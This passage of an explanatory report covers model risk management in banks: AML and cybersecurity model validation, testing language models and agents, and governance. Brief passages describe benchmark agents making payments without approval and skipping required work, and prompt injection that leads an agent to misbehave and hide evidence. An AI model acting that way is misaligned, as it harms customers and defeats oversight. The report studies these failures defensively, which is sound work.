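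The police rarely know what came of a bank's report, so they can seldom tell the bank. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that most law enforcement agencies did not record whether reports had helped their cases, so FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to produce annual statistics on arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them for the first edition. The department has since acted on both of GAO's recommendations, and its second edition contained more data.

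According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, including 2.8 million from banks and other deposit-takers. Courts convicted 2,795 FBI suspects linked to those reports or to banks' routine reports on large cash transactions. Dividing convictions by reports would be misleading, because the FBI is only one of many agencies that use the reports, a case may take years, and one conviction may draw on dozens of reports.

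Other figures in the review are more favorable. About 12% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened began with a report from a financial institution, and 91% of surveyed users found the data valuable. These results suggest that the reports are useful as a whole, but a validator needs to know which of the bank's own alerts were useful, and that can't be determined from national totals.

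Validators therefore use the judgement of the bank's investigators as a substitute. Suppose the system raises 2,000 alerts a month and investigators consider 100 of them worth reporting. Validators give the investigators a random sample of 200 from the 20,000 payments that scored just below the alert threshold, and the investigators find 6 worth reporting. That suggests the system misses about 600 suspicious payments in this band, six times as many as it finds, though with such a small sample the number could be from about 200 to 1,300. To catch them all, the bank would have to review all 20,000 payments as well, which is eleven times as many alerts as it reviews now.

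A lender can compare the cost of reviews with the losses they prevent. That comparison is harder for money-laundering reviews, because a bank loses little when a customer launders money unless a regulator finds out. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and TD Bank was among the three institutions it named. Penalties usually punish failures across a whole programme, so they don't help a bank estimate the cost of missing one suspicious payment.

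### How US agencies treated these systems

In a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering (SR 21-8 at the Fed), the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC acknowledged that these models can have different aims from others, because most of them put coverage ahead of efficiency. A bank could reasonably choose a threshold that produces more false alarms in order to miss fewer criminals. The agencies also accepted that a bank might have to test these models differently, since it often lacks information about outcomes.

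The statement gave banks considerable freedom in organising the work. The compliance department, the model risk team or both could oversee a system, and no team had to repeat another's tests. A bank could make less important changes without a new validation, or revalidate only the part it had changed. If the system came from a vendor, the bank needed enough information to understand how it worked and a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

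The guidance that replaced SR 21-8 in April 2026 keeps much of this flexibility, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still let validation vary from model to model. But the agencies no longer state explicitly that coverage may matter more than efficiency. A bank that wants to defend a threshold that produces many false alarms now has to make that argument itself.

Orman, writing for Bank Director, concludes from the new guidance that systems for monitoring transactions and rating customers now rank with credit and market models, and that banks must include them in their model inventories. The ranking is a reasonable reading, since these systems serve a legal duty, but "must" is too strong because the guidance is not enforceable.

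In April, FinCEN proposed a rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), under which it would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness. FinCEN's summary of the proposal (2026) says programmes should concentrate on giving law enforcement the most useful information instead of on "mere technical compliance". That is a sensible aim, but a bank can't make its reports more useful without hearing which ones were useful. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposed rule does not cover greater openness about how law enforcement uses those reports.

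### Cybersecurity

A model that looks for intruders in a bank's computer network has a similar problem with outcomes, since a successful intruder tries to leave no trace. RMA's *The Challenges of Model Risk Management Oversight of Cybersecurity* (2023), by Liming Brotcke, a former head of model validation at Ally Financial, reviews the usual validation steps and finds that several do not fit these models.

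Validators check that the data used for a credit model resemble the bank's own customers. Brotcke argues that data from outside the bank are often better for a security model, because a model trained only on attacks against the bank would miss types of attack it hadn't yet experienced. The usual checks for missing values and outliers also work poorly, because the data are largely activity logs in many formats. Little research has been published on how to design security models, and banks mostly decide for themselves what counts as suspicious.

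Some of these models look for the signatures of earlier attacks, and a validator can test them much as they would a fraud detector. Others are meant to catch new kinds of attack by flagging anything unusual. Past attacks are a weak test of that ability. A bank can partly make up for this by hiring people to attack its systems and counting how many of their attempts the model detects, though the result depends on how inventive they are.

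Security models also need frequent updates, and Brotcke warns that they would be much less effective if the model risk team had to approve each update first. Validators could instead approve the update procedure, as they can for a credit model that retrains automatically, and review the changes afterwards.

Brotcke also argues that a flawed security model does less damage than a flawed credit model, because banks have several layers of defence. This depends on the layers failing independently. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same vendor's list of known threats, as many as one in ten could get through. A bank should therefore find out what the layers share before it gives any of them a low risk rating.

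Expertise may be the hardest shortage to fix. Validators usually come from economics, statistics or finance, while professional competence in security takes roughly a computer science degree and five years' experience. A bank with no one who knows both fields may have to choose between a validator who can't challenge the security team and a security expert who has never validated a model.

### Marketing and hiring

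Banks can quickly see how customers respond to marketing, but a model that predicts who will buy a product may not identify who will buy it because of the marketing. Suppose a model picks 11,000 customers who seem likely to open a savings account. The bank emails 10,000 of them and leaves out the other 1,000 at random. Of the customers emailed, 500 (5%) open an account, which is far above the average for all customers, but so do 40 (4%) of those left out. The email therefore persuaded only about 1% of the people who received it, or 100 customers, and even that estimate is uncertain because the comparison group is small.

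The model correctly predicted who would open an account but was nearly useless for deciding whom to email. Comparing its predictions with outcomes, as a validator would for a credit model, would not have revealed this. A bank can easily test for this problem by leaving a random group of customers without an email, which harms nobody. The same experiment would be much harder to justify if the model were used to choose who received an offer of cheaper credit.

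Hiring models are harder to test. Suppose a bank uses a model to rank 2,000 applicants and hires 50. The bank never finds out how the other 1,950 would have performed. After a year, 21 of the 25 hires with the highest scores are still employed there, compared with 19 of the other 25. A difference of two people could easily be due to chance. Managers' ratings would give the bank more information, but if the managers share the prejudices of those who made earlier hiring decisions, a model that learned from those decisions will seem accurate.

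A validator can still run some tests without outcome data. If the model shortlists 10% of men and 6% of women with similar qualifications, the bank should find out why before using it. The validator can also change details that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and check whether the score changes.

### Do new uses need a new framework?

For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine people in the summer of 2023, each from a different British financial firm, and asked whether their existing arrangements could cope with AI. Four worked for asset managers and one for an investment bank, the only bank in the study. The others worked for a wealth manager, a hedge fund, a financial planning firm and a financial advisory firm.

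One asset manager had avoided AI because its existing models were transparent and worked well. Four firms had added AI to existing work without changing their frameworks. Three of them used it to improve models that guided investments, with the same testing and human checks as before. One investment manager was not worried about whether a person or a machine had generated a trade, since "ultimately the override catches it as it happens". The fourth firm automated office tasks and had already adapted its controls to an earlier kind of automation.

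The other four firms, including the investment bank, used AI for something new, such as checking financial advice or analysing clients. To adapt, all four reorganised human oversight, improved staff training and made plans for a system failure, which in some cases meant going back to manual work. Some held more frequent audits, put risk specialists and developers in the same team, or bought software to explain the models' results. The firms' methods for assessing the risks had changed little, and none had numerical measures of those risks.

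This fits the pattern in fraud, security and hiring, where the principles of model risk management still apply but the usual tests need replacing. It is thin evidence, though, because none of the nine interviewees worked in a risk team and each spoke for a whole firm. McGee found no high-risk uses of AI and acknowledges that more interviews would probably have turned up new themes. The study also did not examine whether any model had failed, so the firms' confidence in their frameworks is only an opinion.

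Firm size, as well as novelty, may explain the difference. All four firms that adapted had more than 1,000 employees, while three of the four that didn't were smaller. Larger firms may have more formal procedures to revise. The investment bank also used AI for trading strategies and portfolio management, which is close to what some of the unchanged firms were doing.

In the article for RMA, Brotcke reports that most banks had validated their anti-money-laundering models, which rate new customers, monitor transactions and screen names against sanctions lists, even though regulators had given banks little practical advice. Validators had learned an unfamiliar subject without a new framework. Brotcke does not report how many faults they found or whether the models improved.

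All the firms in McGee's study that used AI relied on people to catch its mistakes, and several interviewees worried that a convincing wrong answer could fool the person checking it. In a bank, the number of decisions is also a problem. If the million payments in the fraud example were made in one day and each alert took five minutes to review, the bank would need about 113 people working eight-hour shifts to review the alerts, and they still wouldn't see the 100 frauds that the detector missed.

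## Generative models and agents

Staff who check a language model's work need to know how often it makes mistakes and what kind. Validators would normally tell them, but several assumptions behind the usual tests don't hold for a general-purpose language model. Such a model is trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction word by word.

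### Five assumptions that fail

The business loan model only predicts defaults, so its validator knows what to test, but a language model has no single purpose. According to *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), banks use language models to write emails, assess credit risk and predict which trades will fail to settle, and may have hundreds or thousands of new applications to review. An employee can move from a harmless use to a risky one by typing a different request. A bank can therefore approve a language model only for particular uses.

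Most outputs are also not numbers, so there is often no single right answer to compare them with. A summary of a customer's call may leave out the complaint or invent a promise, and two careful readers may disagree about whether the summary is good enough. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, a paper by Wells Fargo staff (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), scores a summary separately for completeness, invented facts and fluency.

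The loan model gives the same borrower the same score every time, so a validator can rerun it and check the developers' results. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same request can therefore produce different answers even when the model is working correctly. Informa Connect, a conference organiser, advises validators to describe how the answers vary over many runs instead of trying to reproduce single answers.

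In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) tested a model on a simple credit decision. They described a borrower who earned €60,000 a year, owed €24,000 a year in debt payments (40% of income) and had missed none. They also told the model that debt payments of 30% to 50% of income meant medium risk. They asked for the risk category in five ways, 100 times each at three temperatures. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording, and the wrong answers put the borrower in the high-risk group.

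One version of the prompt required the category first and an explanation on the next line. In some answers, the model began with "High risk", calculated a ratio of 40%, and then changed the category to medium. A person reading to the end would mark all these answers correct, but software reading only the first line would record some borrowers as high risk. Asking the model to review the ratio did not reliably help. The model was small and cheap, and the best current models would probably make this mistake rarely. But a bank making a million routine decisions has a good reason to choose a cheap model.

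Validators can examine the loan records behind a credit model and notice, for instance, that restaurants are missing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to check the data behind a language model, because there is too much of it. This also makes public tests less useful, since validators can't rule out that the model saw the questions and answers during training. A bank gets better evidence from tests based on its own unpublished documents.

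A bank decides when to change a model it builds itself, but if it uses one through a vendor's online service, it may find that the maker has changed it overnight.

### Renting a model that its maker updates

In their 2026 guidance, the FDIC and the other agencies consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, data and performance and keep checking that it suits its purpose. The guidance excludes generative models, but a bank can still ask the same questions about them.

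| What the bank should understand | How far it can with a rented language model |
|---|---|
| Design | Partly, because the vendor may describe the general method, but nobody can trace how the model will answer a particular request |
| Development data | Hardly at all |
| Performance | Well, for uses that the bank tests itself |
| Whether the model still works | Well, if the bank repeats its tests regularly and after every update |
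| The bank's own additions | Fully, because it writes the instructions and chooses the documents and filters |

A bank can learn a good deal about what a vendor's generative model does in a given use, but very little about why. Its evidence also goes out of date when the vendor updates the model. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on signals from a rented language model. A vendor upgrade could change the fund's returns without triggering an alert, because no single part of the system would be broken.

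An update can improve a model's average performance while making the bank's problem worse. Suppose the model that reads applicants' payslips is tested on 1,000 payslips, of which 900 have a common layout and 100 an unusual one.

| Correct answers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Common layout | 882 of 900 | 896 of 900 |
| Unusual layout | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| All payslips | 97.2% | 97.6% |

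The update raises the overall score but doubles errors on unusual payslips from 10 to 20. If small employers tend to use unusual layouts, their staff will receive most of the wrong loan decisions. A bank that monitored only the overall score would consider the update an improvement.

A contract can give the bank a fixed version for a set period, notice of changes, and time to test the new version before the old one is withdrawn. If the vendor refuses these terms, the bank can limit the model to uses where a sudden change would do little harm. It can also download a publicly released model and run it on its own computers. The bank then controls the version, though it still doesn't know the training data and has to maintain the system itself.

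Specialised vendors offer another option. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a smaller language model, used by more than 40 financial institutions, that looks up a bank's documents before answering a question. If each institution tested the model separately, they would repeat much of the work. The agencies accept validation by outside parties, so the institutions could share one outside review of the model and test only their own documents and instructions, but they would also share any fault the review missed.

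### Whether to validate at all

Most banks skipped validation when they first gave language models to their staff. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 Risk.net commentary, recounts how they classed Microsoft's assistant Copilot as a productivity tool instead of a model. The head of AI at one large global bank defended this, saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model" (a general model that others adapt to particular tasks). Of the 13 banks in Xiao's article, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate them based on the risk.

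Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate with traditional methods. Sharma still wants banks to validate both the system and each application before use, mainly to find weaknesses. Sharma considers human review the most important protection against invented facts. This advice draws on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the validation achieved.

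The two positions differ less than they seem to. Nobody can test a general model on every possible request, but a bank can test whether the model reads payslips correctly. The bank needs to know this before it lends money based on the figures the model extracts.

### Test sets, graders and invented facts

Bhattacharyya and colleagues adapt each part of validation to generative models, though they report no test results. A validator needs a separate test set for each use. The set for a model that summarises calls should include complaints, fraud reports, bereavements and calls with poor sound. The paper suggests using software to group texts by meaning and then sampling from every group, so that the average does not hide poor results on rare kinds of call.

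Validators also change the input in ways that should not affect the summary's meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding spelling mistakes, and check whether the meaning stays the same. They compare the model with a simpler alternative, such as a program that copies the most important sentences of a call. That program can leave things out but cannot invent a sentence, so the language model has to be clearly more useful to justify the extra risk.

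People have to grade at least some of the output. At five minutes each, 10,000 summaries would take them more than 800 hours, so banks can use another language model as a grader and check its grades against human ones. Suppose this grader catches 90% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it flags 670 of the 10,000, the true share of bad summaries is about:

true share = (s − f) / (c − f) = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

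Here s is the share of summaries the grader flags, c is the share of bad ones it catches, and f is the share of good ones it flags by mistake. The estimate is sensitive to f. If f is 4% instead of 5%, the true share of bad summaries is 3.1%. The bank therefore needs people to grade plenty of good summaries as well as bad ones.

Language models sometimes state things that are false or nonsensical but sound plausible, a fault known as hallucination. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated checks for it:

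- Software compares each part of the answer with the source text and scores how likely it is to contradict the source.
- The model answers the same request several times, and the validator looks for facts that change.
- A language model turns the main facts in the answer into questions, answers them separately and compares the results.

Repeating the request exposes guesses but not consistent mistakes. If the model always reads the year-to-date figure on a payslip as monthly income, its answers will all agree, and only a comparison with the payslip will reveal the error.

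*AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of language model and agent software on 230 financial questions and found hallucinations, or invented facts, with every combination. Depending on the combination, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, but 0.9% to 47% of responses contained at least one. The rate per response is higher because a response can contain many claims. If 2% of claims are false and an answer contains 25 independent claims, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A bank should therefore set its limit per answer, because a reader who acts on an answer is exposed to every claim in it.

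In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in about two of its 230 responses. Almost 15% of its claims were true but had no support in the material it had gathered, so a validator could not trace them to a source. The test counted a claim as a hallucination only if that material did not support it and outside evidence contradicted it. A claim based on a misread document might not count, so the full error rate could be higher.

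### Prompts and monitoring

The prompt, which is the set of instructions a bank gives a language model, affects the model's answers so strongly that validators have to review it too. Sharma recommends a library of approved prompts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want validators to try to make the model ignore its instructions or reveal confidential data.

Even a clear prompt is a weak control on what a language model says. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model for the best music album ever, 50 times at each of three temperatures. At the lowest temperature, 90% of answers were *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the user claimed to dislike that album, the model never named it at the lowest temperature but still named it in 4% of answers at the two higher ones. A bank that must never recommend a certain product should use ordinary software to block any answer that mentions the product.

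The same experiment shows how a bank can monitor a model without seeing inside it. The bank asks the same questions regularly and measures how far the answers have moved:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here p and q are the shares of each answer i before and after a change, and D runs from 0 for identical results to 1 for completely different ones. At the lowest temperature, when a user claimed to be American, the share of answers giving *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell from 90% to 36% and the share giving *Abbey Road* rose from 10% to 64%, so D was 0.54. A bank could calculate D after every vendor update, or use it to check whether a customer's nationality affects which savings account the model suggests. Someone still has to decide whether the new answers are worse, because D measures only how much they have changed.

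Bhattacharyya and colleagues also propose keeping records of real requests and collecting users' feedback, which can reveal uses that the validators never thought of. For example, if staff begin asking the call summariser whether a customer deserves compensation, the bank has a new use to test.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the payslip reader makes no mistakes on 300 payslips. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So by the usual statistical standard, the test cannot rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million uses. In general, when a test of n outputs finds no errors, the highest error rate it cannot rule out is roughly 3/n.

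| Outputs tested, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true error rate may be much lower, or even zero. But the bank has to test a great many outputs to show that errors are rare. Checking 30,000 payslips at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the outputs are independent and representative. If the validators ran 30 payslips ten times each, and the result depended mostly on the payslip, they would have closer to 30 observations than 300. The highest plausible error rate would then be almost 10%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a bank cannot verify independence when it can access a model only through the vendor's service. A sample of neat, recent payslips would also be a poor guide to the error rate on crumpled ones.

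If a bank tests a model on 300 payslips, finds an error and corrects the prompt, it needs a fresh sample to test the new prompt, because that prompt has been fitted to the original payslips. If a fresh sample is too expensive, the bank can instead limit the damage from each error, for example by sending an application to a loan officer whenever the payslip and the bank statement disagree.

### From an answer to a system with permissions

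An agent carries out a series of actions, so small error rates compound. For example, an agent that handles refund requests might take 20 steps to read the customer's message, look up the account, check the bank's policy, decide and pay. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 steps succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
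|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

Real agents do not fit this calculation exactly. They can notice and correct a mistake, which makes them more reliable than the table shows. An early mistake can also ruin every later step, so the steps are not independent. The calculation also counts all failures equally, although an agent that gives up and calls a colleague does much less harm than one that pays the wrong person.

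A validator therefore has to look at more than the agent's answers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that the model includes the documents an agent searches, the tools it uses and the software that coordinates its steps, as well as the language model. If the bank raises the refund agent's limit from $50 to $5,000, the language model doesn't change and any test of its answers would give the same result, but the worst single mistake becomes 100 times as expensive.

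*Belief at Risk* (2026) adds that agents belong to the mathematics of control, because each action can change what the agent sees next. A fixed list of questions cannot capture this. For example, an agent that closes an account by mistake may later look it up, see that it is closed, and refuse a legitimate refund. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an unexpected action can create a weakness even when it serves the agent's goal, and that the problems can compound if the agent carries on.

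*Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on 50 banking tasks in 1,600 attempts. The agents often reached an acceptable decision without doing the required work. They also misused relevant information they had read and made payments without a matching approval. A validator who compared only the final decisions with the right answers would have missed many of these failures. To catch them, a validator needs the complete record of what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved each payment. The tasks are private so that future models cannot learn them, which also makes the results harder for others to check.

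In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (2026), Cao wants banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of an error and who can intervene. For the refund agent, the answers might be a limit of $50 per refund, a customer's right to have a person review the decision, and a supervisor who can stop all payments at once.

### An agent's risk as a credit loss

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose measuring an agent's risk with the formula banks use for expected losses on loans. Both work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They begin with the probability of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps:

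P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Here h is the chance of harm at each step. They multiply P by the severity of the harm the bank cannot undo and by the agent's reach, meaning how much its action can affect. The table applies this method to the refund agent with invented numbers and sets every harmful refund at the limit.

| Loan | Agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | 20 steps with a 0.05% chance of harm each, or about 1% |
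| Loss given default | Harm the bank cannot undo | It catches 80% in time and recovers 75% of those, leaving 40% |
| Exposure at default | Reach | $5,000 per refund |

The expected loss is 1% × 40% × $5,000, or $20 per task, which is $2 million a year for 100,000 tasks. Improving detection from 80% to 90% would reduce the annual loss to about $1.6 million, while cutting the refund limit to $500 would reduce it to $200,000. The bank can use the formula to compare controls that belong to different departments on the same scale.

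Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that multiplying the three averages can understate the risk. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message may make the agent misbehave, conceal the evidence and gain access to more accounts at the same time. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks affected only 3% of tasks but caused 98% of the worst 1% of outcomes. A bank that estimated each factor from ordinary days would miss this effect.

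When an agent's actions can't be reversed, detecting mistakes afterwards may not keep losses within a bank's limit. Suppose 0.59% of tasks end in an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Those tasks make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss among the worst 1% is at least $29,500. If the bank's limit for that average is $2,500, it has to prevent the agent from taking those actions, because better detection or reversal of mistakes can't recover the losses.

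The result assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the action. If a person reviews each payment beforehand and stops 90% of the bad ones, the lower bound falls to about $3,000, which is still above the limit. Advance approval can therefore prevent bad payments, but it has to be very reliable.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that there is no equivalent of capital for agents, because money cannot undo a leak of customers' data. Their claim is too broad, because capital can cover ordinary financial losses. A bank can absorb a wrong refund as easily as a bad loan, and banks already hold capital against losses from failed processes and systems.

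The formula's main weakness is a lack of data. All the paper's numbers are illustrative, and it calls calibration the central unsolved problem. A bank has decades of records on defaults, but it may have only a few months of records on an agent whose vendor has changed the model twice. Attackers also adapt, so past rates of harm may not hold. The formula can help a bank compare permissions, but any dollar figure it gives is mostly a guess until banks have recorded far more incidents and near misses.

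If 50 agents run on the same language model, one bad update can affect all of them at once, so the bank should not count them as 50 separate small risks. A backup agent doesn't help much if it uses the same model. This part of the proposal needs little data.

### What banks have deployed

Banks have been quicker to give language models to staff than to let agents act alone. Mousavizadeh and Ayles judged in *Why agentic is so hard* (mid-2025) that banks were promising more on agents than they delivered. Finadium's *Evident*, a summary of that article, adds that BNY and Capital One launched agents but kept people involved at every stage.

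Later figures suggest some progress. In an American Banker survey reported in EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI*, 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents and another 33% said theirs was running pilots. SoundHound AI, which sells agents, paid for the survey. The figures also depend on what each bank calls an agent. Alexander and Xiao warned in *An agentic bank?* (October 2026) that banks' claims about adoption deserve scepticism because the industry has no clear definition.

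Blue Buddy, an assistant at BBVA in Peru, searches product manuals, regulations and procedures to answer questions. Global Finance's *AI In Finance* presents it as an agent, but it carries much less risk than an agent that moves money, because someone has to act on its answer before it has any effect.

NatWest researchers built an agent that questions customers in distress and directs each case to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on simulated customers based on historical records and reports a 30.6% increase in the accuracy of classifying past cases. Simulation lets a bank test thousands of conversations without upsetting real customers. But a simulated customer may explain a problem more clearly than a frightened person would, so the bank also needs to check a sample of real conversations.

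The clearest evidence of failure comes from tests such as *Bank-World*, since banks have little reason to publish their own mistakes. Failures of deployed systems in other industries are also relevant. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a tribunal's ruling that Air Canada was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A bank should expect the same argument if its chatbot misstates the penalty for repaying a mortgage early.

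### Model risk, software or operational risk?

The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud argue that banks should keep relying on established model risk frameworks for generative AI, because those frameworks already cover validation, governance and risk reduction. Google sells generative models to banks and would benefit if banks could fit them into existing procedures. A better argument for the same position is that validators have the statistical training to estimate how often a model fails and for whom. Banks need those estimates because a language model may answer correctly 99 times and wrongly the next, whereas testers of traditional software assume that a program which passes today will pass tomorrow if nobody changes it.

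The case for software assurance and operational risk controls is strongest for agents. A payment system that rejects unapproved payments will stop an agent from making one, whereas a better estimate of the agent's error rate will not. Software engineers know how to restrict access, release changes gradually and keep records that let them reverse mistakes. Operational risk managers plan for failures whatever their cause, including vendor outages.

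*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) considers agents that help validators by reading documents and drafting findings. It argues that such an agent must never have the authority to waive tests or approve models. It also criticises comparisons with manual work, because the gains attributed to the agent include those from digitising the evidence and running fixed tests automatically. A fair comparison would be with ordinary software that does those two things, and it can show that a bank doesn't need an agent.

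Permissions alone do not ensure that an agent makes good decisions. If an agent that can issue refunds of up to $50 wrongly pays 10,000 claims of $40 each, the bank loses $400,000 even though the agent never exceeds its limit. The bank needs separate methods for limiting what the agent can do and for checking whether its decisions are right.

| Question about the refund agent | Most suitable method |
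|---|---|
| How often does it misjudge a claim? | Validation on past claims that people have already settled |
| Does it treat some customers worse? | Validation with the same claim under different names and ages |
| Can it pay without approval? | Software tests that try to make it do so, and a block in the payment system |
| How much could it lose in a day? | Operational limit on total refunds |
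| What if the vendor's service fails? | Operational plan for staff to take over |

Model risk methods cover most of what matters for the payslip reader, which only produces a figure. For the refund agent, the bank should start with permissions, because they limit the loss even if every estimate of the error rate is wrong. Validating the model and setting permissions still depend on each other. For example, validators may accept a 2% error rate because each refund is at most $50, and the technology team may later raise the limit to $5,000 because the agent has passed validation. A change in permissions should therefore trigger a new validation, just as a change in the model would.

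## Who should govern AI in a bank

Banks disagree about who should oversee AI, including who should notice when an AI agent's refund limit rises from $50 to $5,000. According to WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management*, some banks treat AI as a model risk and leave it to specialists, while others treat it as an enterprise risk for senior leaders to oversee. So far, model risk teams mostly have control.

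The camps overlap, because most model risk teams already report to a senior risk manager. Control by a model risk team can also be weak in practice, since most of the banks in Xiao's 2026 article did not validate language models by default. The camps mainly disagree about who should approve an AI tool for use and who should monitor it afterwards.

### The case for the model risk team

The argument for leaving AI with the specialists has four steps:

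1. AI harms a bank mainly by producing wrong output.
2. The bank can find out how often the output is wrong only by testing it.
3. The model risk team has the testers, the inventory and the independence, and no other department has all of them.
4. The team should therefore decide which AI tools the bank uses.

The second and third steps are hard to dispute. The first is true of a tool that reads payslips but doubtful for an agent, which can do harm through the systems it has access to even if its answers are usually right.

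The fourth step goes too far. A validator can establish that an agent misjudges 2% of claims, but the head of the payments business has to answer for whether the bank accepts that error rate. That decision depends on what the mistakes cost customers and how often staff make the same ones.

Model risk teams also lack the staff to review everything. The largest banks in the RMA's survey had an average of 115 validation staff. If a bank has 1,000 AI applications and each takes one validator six weeks, a team of 115 would need more than a year to review them all, even if it did no other work.

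### The case for senior leadership

People who favour senior oversight of AI point first to the variety of harms it can cause, which examiners' questions now reflect. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve are asking whether a tool can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether vendors' subcontractors meet the bank's standards, and who has the authority to switch a tool off. Few validators have training in data access, subcontractor standards or shutdown authority.

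The next premise is that only a senior executive has the power to drop a vendor or stop an agent that another department depends on. The last is that somebody has to see the bank's AI use as a whole, because one vendor's model may run dozens of tools in departments that rarely talk to each other.

These premises support giving senior leaders the final say, but they don't show that those leaders can judge the tools themselves. A committee that hears "98% accurate" can't tell whether the figure is good or whom the other 2% affects. Responsibility can also become vague when all the senior leaders share it.

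"Enterprise risk" can mean adding AI to the bank's list of risks, next to credit and market risk, or having the people in charge of each existing risk account for how AI affects it. The first approach gives the bank a single AI report, but the new AI department may argue with the fraud department over who handles a fraud that an AI agent made possible. The second avoids that argument but makes the bank's total AI risk harder to see.

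### Committees that route each risk to a specialist

A bank can combine the two approaches. The department that wants a tool fills in a form stating what the tool will do, what data it will use and who supplies it. A small office sends the tool to the relevant specialists, such as validators to check its error rate and lawyers to review its effect on customers. A committee of senior managers settles disagreements and decides the most dangerous cases.

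The committee cannot decide every case. At 20 cases a month, it would need more than four years to review 1,000 AI tools. If it reviews only the riskiest 5%, it can finish in three meetings, so the arrangement depends on how well the bank sorts its tools by risk beforehand.

A more serious weakness is that specialists may each approve their own part of a tool without anyone judging the whole. American Banker asks who is accountable if an agent's decisions disadvantage a protected group, and whether the bank can name the person responsible when examiners find a fault. The 2011 guidance gave each model an owner and an independent validator. Each tool still needs one person who is accountable for everything it does, because a committee is a poor substitute for an owner.

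*Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, advice to banks from the accountancy firm BNN, predicts that examiners will ask who owns AI governance and whether AI comes up in discussions of enterprise risk. A bank with named owners and a committee can answer both questions, but one with only a validation policy will struggle with the second.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC gave its own answer on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which came with a framework for examiners. The OCC took the title from Executive Order 14434 and uses it as its new term for AI, including the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Staff prepared the framework with help from AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

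The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two groups. The questions in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it only pay refunds, or also change account details? |
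| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could it lose before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Can a customer's message trick it into paying? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Who answers for its mistakes? |
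| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How quickly can staff take over? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank show why it paid a particular refund? |

Model risk management is only one of the sixteen, but the OCC now extends it to tools that the agencies' April guidance left out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that some model risk management principles may be useful for developing, validating and monitoring AI. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of failure, how fast the tool changes, whether it gives different answers to the same request, and how much it relies on a vendor. For the refund agent, this could mean a short test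 after every vendor update instead of a long validation every few years.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, as when a clerk confirms each refund. A person "on the loop" watches the agent work and can step in. The OCC wants that person to have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, which rules out a supervisor who sees payments only in the next morning's report.

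### Rating AI by what it can do

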